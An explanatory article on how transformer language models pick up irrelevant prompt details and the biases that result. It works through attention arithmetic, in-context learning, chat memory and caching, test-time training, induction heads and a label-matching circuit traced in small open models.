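# How transformers pick up accidental patterns from the prompt, and the biases and apparent preferences that result

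## How a transformer reads a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes a piece of text called the prompt, predicts what is likely to come next, adds a word or part of a word, and repeats the process with the longer text. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer calculates each new word from the text before it, which usually includes details that are irrelevant to the task, and some of these details still change the answer.

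*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o continued the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". When "green" replaced "yellow", the model continued with "landscape architect". A favourite colour is poor evidence of anyone's job, and explaining why it affected the model's answers requires some detail about how a transformer processes a prompt.

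### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The context window is all the text a model can read when it produces the next token, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a context window of 131,072 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens.

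A transformer's weights are numbers, fixed by training, that define what the model computes. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes anew from the current text. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the word "yellow" affects GPT-4o's answer through the activations.

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b this is a list of 2,880 numbers. It starts as a vector that stands for the token alone, and then the model's layers, 36 in this case, add to it one after another. A layer has two parts. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at one position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

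$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output but before the MLP has. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so what a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

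The word "yellow" can affect the computation at the word "a", four words later, only through attention. Attention consists of many heads running in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b, each of which lets one position collect information from others. Attention holds less than one per cent of that model's weights. Almost all the rest are in the MLPs, which, according to Barez and colleagues, often retrieve facts.

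In GPT-style models, a rule called the causal mask lets an attention head collect information only from the current token and earlier ones. The model therefore computes the activations at "yellow" without access to "works". The vector at "yellow" cannot reflect a question that comes later, but the final position can draw on everything before it. Attention by itself treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection, so the model also needs information about each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added a position signal to each token's starting vector, and many newer models build position into the attention scores.

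After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The surrounding software picks a token, either the most probable or a weighted random draw, and appends it to the text. The model produced "School bus driver" one token at a time. Once "school" was in the context, "bus" became much more likely to come next, so a small change in the first token's probabilities can determine the whole answer.

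### How attention hands out weight

For a single head at position $i$, the calculation is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three weight matrices to produce three short vectors, called the query, key and value. The query $q_i$ belongs to the position collecting information, the key $k_j$ belongs to a position $j$ that might supply it, and the value $v_j$ is what that position would supply. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the query and key point the same way. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores $s_{ij}$ in a workable range. The middle expression, called softmax, raises $e$ (about 2.718)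 to the power of each score and divides by the total to give positive weights $w_{ij}$ that sum to one. The causal mask stops the sums at $i$. The output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values, which the head multiplies by one more matrix and adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a head compares its query with three tokens and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then suppose the prompt contains a fourth token that is irrelevant to the task but happens to score 1.

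| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight among three | Weight among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Irrelevant token | 1 | 2.72 | – | 0.20 |

The new token takes a fifth of the total weight, the same as B, because it matches equally well. The three original tokens all lose the same proportion of their weight. The formula assigns weight only by how well each token matches, with no separate step to check whether the token is relevant to the task.

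Training shapes the matching, and in a good model a high score usually goes to something useful. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how this works in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It breaks attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. One prompt asked when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. The heads that retrieved the answer gave weight to 1945 because earlier computation had put a "correct answer" feature on those tokens, and the heads' queries matched it. When the researchers weakened that feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer changed. Relevance entered the score as another feature to match, so a token that wrongly carries that feature, or merely resembles what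 the query matches, gains weight in the same way.

The same lead in score also gives a token less weight as the text gets longer. A token that scores 2 points above each of its rivals gets 42 per cent of the weight against ten rivals and 0.7 per cent against a thousand. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the lead needed to hold a fixed share grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. A token needs a lead of about 6.9 points to keep half the weight against a thousand equal rivals.

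Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured the effect in a small model they had trained to pick out the one document that answers a query. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, roughly a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Some individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so the match had partly survived, but the many other documents outweighed it. Scaling the attention scores with the logarithm of the collection's size and letting fewer documents take part raised the success rate on one set of web-search questions from 0.2 to 20 per cent. The researchers had trained the model on only 256 documents at a time, so this was an extreme test and doesn't show how an ordinary model handles a page of text.

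Because the weights sum to one, a head must assign all its weight even when no token is useful. The weight often goes to a token with hardly any content, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads. A token with a large weight may still have little influence, because its value may be close to zero. Some newer designs allow the weights to sum to less than one. In gpt-oss, OpenAI added a learned term to the softmax denominator, which allows a head to attend to nothing. If that term equalled 2.72 in the example with three tokens, their weights would be 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07, and the remaining 0.20 would go to no token. The term helps a head ignore weak matches, but it does not distinguish a relevant match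 from an accidental one of the same strength.

### Learning a task from the prompt

The same matching lets a model do a task specified only in the prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the prompt labels the film review "Subpar acting." as Negative and "Beautiful film." as Positive, then presents "Amazing." without a label. A capable model fills in Positive. Each solved example in the prompt is called a demonstration.

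*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made the ability widely known with GPT-3, whose context window typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right with an instruction alone, 68.0 per cent with one demonstration and 71.2 per cent with several.

Attention links the new case to the solved ones. According to *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025), the row of attention weights for the new case relates it to each demonstration. Induction heads do part of the copying by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of whatever followed it. How far this counts as learning is unsettled. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in training. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin,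 Munn and colleagues say that models can pick up patterns absent from their training, but that the mechanisms remain largely unknown.

Demonstrations are consistent with more than one task. The two labelled reviews differ in sentiment, but they also differ in order, and one mentions acting while the other mentions film. "Label it Positive if it mentions a film" fits both examples. The model's training makes sentiment the likelier reading, since nothing in the prompt rules out the other one. If a model can use any regularity in its context to infer the task, it can also use accidental ones.

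### In-context bias and its three sources

In-context bias is a change in a model's output caused by a feature of the prompt that is irrelevant to the task. Researchers can detect it with a minimal pair, which is two prompts that differ only in that feature. If the model's answer changes between the two, the model has a bias.

The method comes from linguistics. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) credits Marvin and Linzen with applying it to the systematic evaluation of language models in 2018. They compared sentences that differed in, for instance, whether the verb agreed with its subject, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. A later benchmark, BLiMP, has 67,000 such pairs. A good model responds to the difference between the sentences in these grammar tests, but it should not respond to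 the difference between the prompts in a test for bias.

The yellow and green prompts are close to an ideal pair because they differ by only one word. Gonen and colleagues mostly compared a prompt such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with a control that left out the first sentence, so the two differed in length as well as content. For some prompts they wrote fuller controls to reduce that difference. A model that draws its words at random can also answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so a single pair of outputs is weak evidence that the change in the prompt had an effect. Gonen and colleagues ran each prompt ten times where they could. An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities can compare those directly.

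It is harder to settle which features of a prompt should not matter. Writers usually include details for a reason. An author who mentions that a man likes yellow and then turns to his job may well be setting up a connection, so "school bus driver" would be a fair guess at how the passage continues. Gonen and colleagues therefore call an influence undue when the link between prompt and continuation is stronger than one would expect in natural text. They concede that people disagree about whether the behaviour is surprising, and that it is not always harmful. Whether the influence is appropriate depends on the task. A model that has to estimate someone's occupation has no good reason to use his favourite colour, but the connection might be welcome in a children's story.

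*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) collects earlier findings in which irrelevant context, the position of information and formatting alone changed results while the task stayed the same. Sorting these effects by their source is useful because the remedies differ.

Some biases come from regularities in the prompt itself, such as a label that happens to appear more often than the others. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four solved examples of a fact-completion task and then a new question. The model repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2 per cent of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7 per cent of the time. Such a bias can arise without any prior link between the words involved, and it should go away when the experimenter balances the examples.

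Other biases appear when a word in the prompt triggers an association the model learned in training, as in the bus driver example. Outsiders cannot trace the computation because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights, but the transformer architecture makes one route likely. Attention heads at the final position would give some weight to "yellow" and add information about it to the residual stream. Later layers, trained on text in which yellow and school buses occur together, would then raise the score of "school". Balancing the prompt would not help, because the association is in the weights and a single word is enough to trigger it. Training also produces biases that need no trigger. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 chose the label "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a set of texts spread evenly over 14 topics.

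The order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's predictions even when the examples stay the same. Zhao and colleagues took sets of four labelled film reviews and tried every order. Reordering alone could move the small GPT-3 from 54.3 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance, to 93.4 per cent. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90 per cent of its predictions were negative. The position of the last example outweighed the greater frequency of positive labels, which should have pushed the model towards positive. An experiment that varied the label counts and the order together could easily have missed both effects.

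## Why a conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged

In ordinary use, a conversation does not change the model's weights. When a chatbot picks up a detail early in a conversation and keeps using it, the detail exists only in the text of the conversation and in the activations the model computes from that text. This limits how long an accidental association can last and whom it can affect. Most chatbots with a memory also leave the weights unchanged, but some experimental methods do change them while a model reads.

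### A three-turn chat

Suppose a user is writing a story with a chatbot. In her first message, she says that her character Tom likes yellow and asks for a surname, and the model suggests Ashby. In her second, she asks for a street name, and in her third, she asks what Tom does for a living. Before the third reply, software outside the model joins the three messages and two replies into one text, with markers showing who wrote what. The model computes its answer from that text.

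Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models can see this in the interface they use. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes it as stateless by default, so developers have to send the whole conversation with every request. In its example, the first request contains the message "Hello, Claude" and is 12 tokens long. The second adds the reply and a new question to that message, and is 30 tokens long. Anthropic is also testing a service that keeps the transcript on its servers, so that developers send only the new messages. Anthropic deletes the transcript within an hour of its last use.

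A conversation affects the model through the transcript, even if the conversation never took place. Anthropic lets developers write the model's earlier replies themselves. A developer could insert a reply in which Claude says that Tom drives a bus, and the model would compute its next answer from that sentence as if it had produced it.

Because of the causal mask, a later message cannot change the activations at "yellow", so the model does not need to recompute them at each turn. Later positions need only the keys and values from earlier positions, so serving software can save those in a key-value cache and run the model on the new tokens alone. OpenAI does this by default. Its recent models can reuse a saved opening of 1,024 tokens or more, usually at a tenth of the normal price, and the saved data lasts at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer pays for that. The opening has to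 match exactly. If the user changes "yellow" to "green", the model has to process everything from that word onwards again, since any later position may have drawn on it.

For the third reply, the model computes activations for the new message, and attention heads compare the new queries with the saved keys, including the one at "yellow". The software then picks the tokens of the reply one at a time. At every step the hardware reads the weights and writes activations, but never changes the weights.

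Some systems replace the earlier messages in a long conversation with a shorter version. If that version leaves out Tom's favourite colour, the colour can affect the next answer only through traces in the remaining text.

### What training does differently

Training changes the weights in three steps. The first is to compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction was. For next-token prediction the usual loss is

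$$L = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.20 gives 1.61. The second step works backwards through the model to find the gradient, which shows how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The third step writes new weights:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla_W L$$

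The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the gradient for one weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, that weight falls by 0.005. Training repeats this update over a huge amount of text.

A chat contains enough information to compute a loss. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) point out in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* that every token in a prompt is the correct prediction for what follows the tokens before it. Ordinary serving software doesn't compute that loss, find the gradients or write to the weights. The people who run the models choose this arrangement, although transformers don't require it. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) call it "train then deploy" in *In-Place Test-Time Training* and say that the success of large language models rests largely on it.

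Correcting a chatbot doesn't train it either. A message saying the last answer was wrong adds tokens to the context, and those may well improve the next answer, but the software doesn't compute a gradient from them. Extra computation, such as searching or sampling many answers, can also improve a single reply but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards, according to *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models keep learning.

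If the user opens a new chat and asks what Tom's job is without mentioning a colour, the model has no access to the old conversation. The general link between yellow and school buses is still in the weights, and it can affect the answer as soon as she mentions yellow again. A new chat therefore helps locate the source of a bias. If the bias disappears, it depended on the old conversation, but if it remains, it comes from the weights or from text that both chats share, such as the provider's hidden instructions.

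Fixed weights also let a provider serve many people with the same model at once. Each conversation has its own activations, so Tom's favourite colour cannot change a stranger's answer. OpenAI doesn't share caches of saved keys and values between organisations. Within one organisation, two requests can reuse the same cache only if their openings are identical, so reuse saves computation without carrying details from one text into a different one. However, a person who submits guesses and watches for cache hits may learn what another user has sent, so OpenAI lets developers separate their customers' caches to help prevent this.

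### Chatbots with a memory

Many chatbots now recall things from earlier conversations. According to their providers, the products do this by saving information outside the model and supplying it again as context, which doesn't require changing the model's weights.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT may use. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, as it does with custom instructions. It gives the user's favourite colour as an example of a detail to save. So a person could start an apparently empty chat, ask for career advice and have "likes yellow" in the context without having typed it there.

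The newest version of ChatGPT's memory needs less prompting from the user. The first, from April 2024, mostly saved details when a user asked it to. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats, and in June 2026 it began to release a more capable version. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes this as letting ChatGPT "learn from many conversations", but the process produces a regularly revised memory that supplies context to new chats. In one example, a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera setup, and ChatGPT uses its memory of the user's camera, housing and flash units to recommend a compatible part instead of giving a general checklist. In another, the memory is out of date, and ChatGPT suggests takeaway places open in Singapore to a user who has already returned from there.

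Claude's memory is similar. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat. Users can read, edit or delete each topic, and an edit applies to every later conversation. Claude can also search old chats, and the searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, which are requests from the model to outside software. Giving users this kind of control over a fact stored in the weights would be much harder, because training spreads its changes over many numbers that also serve other purposes.

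Anyone testing a chatbot for in-context bias therefore has to check that a new chat starts without old text. ChatGPT has a temporary chat that can run without existing memories or custom instructions, but the user has to select "Unpersonalized" before it starts. In Claude, pausing memory stops it from using what it has saved, and a separate switch turns off searches of past chats. An experimenter who calls a model through a stateless interface has more control because the request contains the whole conversation.

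### Training on past chats

A conversation can still affect the weights of a later model. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Users can turn this setting off and still let ChatGPT recall past chats, because memory is a separate setting. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces.

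Training of this kind happens after the conversation, in a separate process that computes a loss and gradients and produces new weights. The chat in progress continues with the old weights. An association learned this way could affect a later model's responses to people who never saw the conversation. One remark about Tom would probably have little effect among so much other text, but a pattern that recurs across many chats could have more.

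### Weights that change during use

Test-time training methods are an exception because they update some of a model's weights while it processes a text. Researchers call these fast weights, and call the weights that stay fixed after training slow weights. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) distinguishes the two by function: fast weights hold a memory of the current sequence, and slow weights determine how the model writes to and reads from that memory.

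Feng and colleagues' method, In-Place TTT, uses weights that a transformer already has. The last matrix in an MLP turns the MLP's internal activations into the vector that it adds to the residual stream. In-Place TTT makes this matrix the fast one in some of the layers and leaves the MLP's other matrices alone. The model reads the text in chunks, and chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. It first processes a chunk with the current matrix and then updates the matrix before the next chunk:

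$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \eta\, V^{\top} Z$$

Each row of $Z$ holds the MLP's internal activations at one token. The matching row of $V$ is a target that includes information about the tokens that follow. In the simplest version, the target is the vector for the next token. If an early chunk contains "Tom Ashby", the update associates the activations at "Tom" with the vector for "Ashby". When "Tom" appears in a later chunk and produces similar activations, the changed matrix adds some of the "Ashby" vector to the output, making "Ashby" a more likely continuation. An induction head has a similar effect through attention. The update includes no separate test of whether one token followed another for a good reason, so it can also store accidental sequences in the fast weights.

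Feng and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available model with 4 billion weights. They gave two copies the same extra training on about 35 billion tokens, except that only one copy used the method. On RULER, a set of tests for finding and using information in long texts, the fast weights raised the score from 74.3 to 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the score fell slightly, from 96.6 to 96.1 per cent.

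Ouyang and colleagues changed what the update stores. Their method, TTT-NTP, takes its target from the same layer's activations at the next position, which already reflect the context up to that point. When someone uses the model, it first reads the prompt with its normal weights. The software then solves for the change $\Delta W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Y - (W + \Delta W)X \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

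$X$ contains the MLP activations from at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt, and $Y$ contains the targets. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages large changes. The software adds a scaled $\Delta W$ to the matrix before the model writes its answer and restores the original matrix afterward.

TTT-NTP improved the average RULER score of four released models by between 2.9 and 4.1 points, on texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the earlier In-Place TTT with matching data and computing power, and it didn't improve on the released models. Feng and colleagues had compared In-Place TTT with a model given the same extra training, not with the released model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they leave some doubt about how much a user would gain from In-Place TTT.

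Both methods change weights temporarily. In-Place TTT resets the fast weights between documents to stop information leaking from one to the next, and TTT-NTP restores them after each answer. The model would still lose the information about Tom's favourite colour before the next text began. A provider serving many people would need a separate version of the changed matrices for each conversation, much as it needs a separate cache now.

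Feng and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and Ouyang and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion. Neither group reports a commercial product that uses its method. Public documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic describes caches and transcripts and doesn't mention weights that change during a chat, although companies don't publish everything about how they run their models. Related designs replace some or all of the attention with a memory that changes as the model reads, and Kim and Kothari also count these as test-time learning. The memory in the models they tested is still weak. After training meant to improve it, a 1.3-billion-weight version of one such model, DeltaNet, answered only 9.6 per cent of questions correctly when the relevant facts were in texts of about 8,000 tokens.

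### Context as an implicit weight update

Some researchers describe in-context learning as a kind of weight update. In the best-developed version of this idea, Dherin and colleagues prove that context has the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to its MLP weights.

Let $a$ be the output of attention at the current token without some piece of context, and let $a'$ be the output with it. The first matrix of the MLP, $W$, normally multiplies $a'$. The theorem concerns a changed matrix that gives the same result when it multiplies $a$, so that $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$. Many matrices satisfy this. As long as $a$ is not zero, the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

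$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $a$. The numerator is a column times a row, so $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers as before, so its output is also the same. This form leaves out the residual stream. With the stream included, the equivalence also requires changing a vector that the MLP adds to its output.

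Take a case with only two dimensions. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, and suppose that the context changes the attention output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The difference is $(0,1)$ and $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is 1, so

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patched matrix $W + \Delta W$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, just as the context did.

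Suppose that at another token the same context changes the attention output from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$. The first patch leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged, so this token needs another patch, with rows $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The theorem gives a different patch for each token, whereas a training step changes one set of weights that the model uses for every token.

The model never computes any of these patches. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the calculation with changed weights is "never performed on the hardware". A normal run doesn't compute the difference $a' - a$ either, so to find it, a researcher has to run the attention layer with the context and again without it. When the context is gone, $a'$ equals $a$ and the patch is zero, so the equivalence provides no way for an association to carry over into the next chat.

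Dherin and colleagues also connect their result to gradient descent, the procedure behind the training steps above. Adding the context one token at a time produces a sequence of imaginary matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$. They show that each step, $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, can be written as a gradient step on a suitable loss. They note that this is largely algebra, because such a loss exists for any sequence of additions. The result holds even for prompts that contain no task and for models with random weights. They see the form of the gradient as the substantive part of the result, because it measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

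The match with learning is much closer in one special case. Dherin and colleagues remove the softmax from attention, reduce the MLP to a single linear layer and choose the weights by hand. The prompt lists pairs of numbers $x$ and $y$, followed by a new $x$. The block's prediction for the new $x$ then equals the prediction obtained after one gradient step on the squared error over all the pairs.

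Suppose the pairs are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, and the starting rule predicts $y = 0$ for every $x$. The gradient of half the squared error is $-(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = -10$. A learning rate of 0.1 changes the rule to $y = x$, which predicts 3 for $x = 3$. A rate of 0.2 gives $y = 2x$, which fits both pairs exactly. The construction proves that a transformer-like block can carry out a step of learning within its activations, but not that a language model trained on ordinary text does so when given a few labelled film reviews.

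Later work extended the equivalence to more realistic models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covered every token position, blocks after the first, and the layer normalisation that rescales activations. It confirmed the result on a five-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extended the equivalence to the designs behind Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and other current models. For a Gemma block, the equivalent update consists of rank-one patches to two MLP matrices and a change to a vector that scales the MLP's output.

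Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on small versions of Gemma 3 by asking for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. A patched model that never received the request produced the same tokens and almost the same scores as the original model with the request. The researchers computed new patches for every token of the answer, each time first running the original model on the full context to record the activations that the patches had to reproduce. They note that infinitely many other weight changes would give the same output, so the prompt doesn't correspond to one particular update.

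Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate the many patches with one fixed patch that could replace a prompt. A developer who added such a patch to a model would turn the equivalence into a real change to its weights, and any accidental pattern the patch had captured would affect every later conversation until someone removed the patch.

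## How attention matches and copies earlier text

The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so an association that exists only in the prompt has to reach the answer through attention. Researchers have traced how this happens in a few simple cases. The best understood case involves the induction head, which relies on exact repetition. In 2026, researchers traced a more elaborate version that matches whole sentences by meaning and lets a model use invented labels after a few examples.

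### The induction head

Suppose a story mentions Tom Ashby and, several sentences later, uses the word "Tom" again. If each name is one token, an induction head raises the probability that "Ashby" comes next, even if the name "Tom Ashby" never appeared in training. In general, when a text has the form A B … A, the head raises the probability that B comes next.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, examined them in a transformer with only two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Applied to the story, the steps are:

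1. At "Ashby", the early head gives most of its weight to the position just before. It adds information about "Tom" to the residual stream at "Ashby", which now records both the token itself and the token that preceded it.
2. At the second "Tom", the later head produces a query that matches the mark "the token before me was Tom". The key at "Ashby" contains that mark, so "Ashby" gets a high attention score.
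3. The later head copies the value at "Ashby" to the current position, which raises the score of "Ashby" as the next token.

The process needs two layers because the vector at "Ashby" initially contains nothing about "Tom". An early head must add that information before a later head can match the second "Tom" to it.

None of these steps depends on why B followed A. A surname is a good guess after "Tom", but if the story had said "Tom coughed", the same two heads would promote "coughed". The usual test for induction heads uses meaningless text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. They scored each head by how much of its attention went to the token after the current token's earlier copy. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ran a similar test on eight small open models.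 The best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Such a head responds as readily to accidental pairings as to intended ones, though other parts of the model can outweigh it.

Copying earlier text often predicts the next token correctly in ordinary text, because names and set phrases repeat within a document. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, counted how often a pair of neighbouring tokens in their training text had already occurred in the same context window. In 31.7 per cent of positions, a model could have found the right token by copying what followed the earlier match. Copying without any test of relevance is therefore right often enough for training to produce heads that do it.

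In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads do much more than complete repeated names, and might be the main source of in-context learning in transformers of any size. They found that the heads form during training at the same point as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, which is visible as a bump in the training loss. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but only correlational evidence for larger models with MLPs.

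### Labelled examples as a memory

A model has to match a film review it has never seen with earlier reviews by meaning in order to label it, because exact repetition does not help. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B do this. These are openly available base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained to follow instructions.

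Each prompt listed short sentences with their labels and ended with a new sentence for the model to label. In one prompt, sentences complaining about a meal were labeled "bar" and sentences about pleasant evenings were labeled "foo". The models could not have learned in training what "foo" meant in this prompt, so they had to use the examples to answer correctly.

Gao and Gao found that the label tokens act as a small memory. After the model has read an example, the residual stream at the label holds the label's identity and the class of the preceding sentence. They call each label position a slot, the label its value and the class its key. These names match the vectors in the attention formula, because heads find a slot through its key vector and copy the label through its value vector. This resembles an induction head, except that the mark at "bar" records that a complaint came before it,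 rather than a specific token such as "Tom".

To test this account, they used minimal pairs and measured each answer by its margin:

$$M = \log p(\text{correct label}) - \log p(\text{other label})$$

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. A margin of zero means the model gives the two labels equal probability, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 2.72.

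In prompts with six examples, Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept its label, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. This in effect mislabelled the example. In Qwen3-4B the margin fell by 2.87 nats on average, which divides the odds of the correct answer by about 18. In a control, they replaced the sentence with a different one of the same class and length, which changed the margin by +0.08 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. The drop therefore came from the change in class rather than wording, and the model used the mistaken pairing as it used the others. Changing the class had much smaller effects in the other two models, 0.23 nats in Llama and 0.33 in SmolLM3, on a larger set of prompts.

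They then located the effect by activation patching, copying activations from one prompt of a pair into the model's run on the other, at the same position. Copying only the key vectors at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen's 36, reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. They also swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which moved the margin by −7.18 nats. For this swap, the value vectors at the label tokens in the same layers carried 86 per cent of the effect. The two results support the claim that a slot stores the class and the label separately.

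The keys come from about twenty middle-layer heads, which Gao and Gao call writers. Each attends from a label back to the words of the sentence it labels and adds that sentence's class to the label's residual stream. With only two classes, one direction is enough, since a shift one way can stand for complaints and a shift the other way for compliments. No writer accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect, and removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

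Some regularities, such as the third letter of a word and rules about digits, never became usable keys, however many examples the prompt contained. The models had no simple internal representation of such features at the point where they had to answer. When Gao and Gao wrote a key into the slots by hand, accuracy on prompts of this kind rose from 50 to 71 per cent, so the rest of the circuit could use a key once it was there. This suggests that only some accidental patterns can mislead a model through this route. For example, if all the complaints in a prompt happened to be in Spanish, the model could probably use the language as a key, because language was one of the classes it handled, but it would probably be unaffected if their third letters all happened to be vowels.

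### How the model finds the matching labels

At the end of the prompt, the model needs the class of the new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, two heads in layers 22 and 23 do much of this work. Patching those two alone carried 40 per cent of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, then match the result against the keys and copy the labels they find. For one reader, the share of attention that goes to matching slots is

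$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

Here $n$ of the $N$ slots match, $L$ is the score of a matching slot, and the other slots score zero. $S$ is the score of the attention sink, which in these models is the first token of the prompt, and $r$ covers the remaining text. The formula is the ordinary softmax with the positions grouped by type. Empirically, fixed values of $L$, $S$ and $r$ describe a head well as the number of matches changes. In prompts with twelve examples, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of the 140 Qwen heads that gave the slots noticeable attention.

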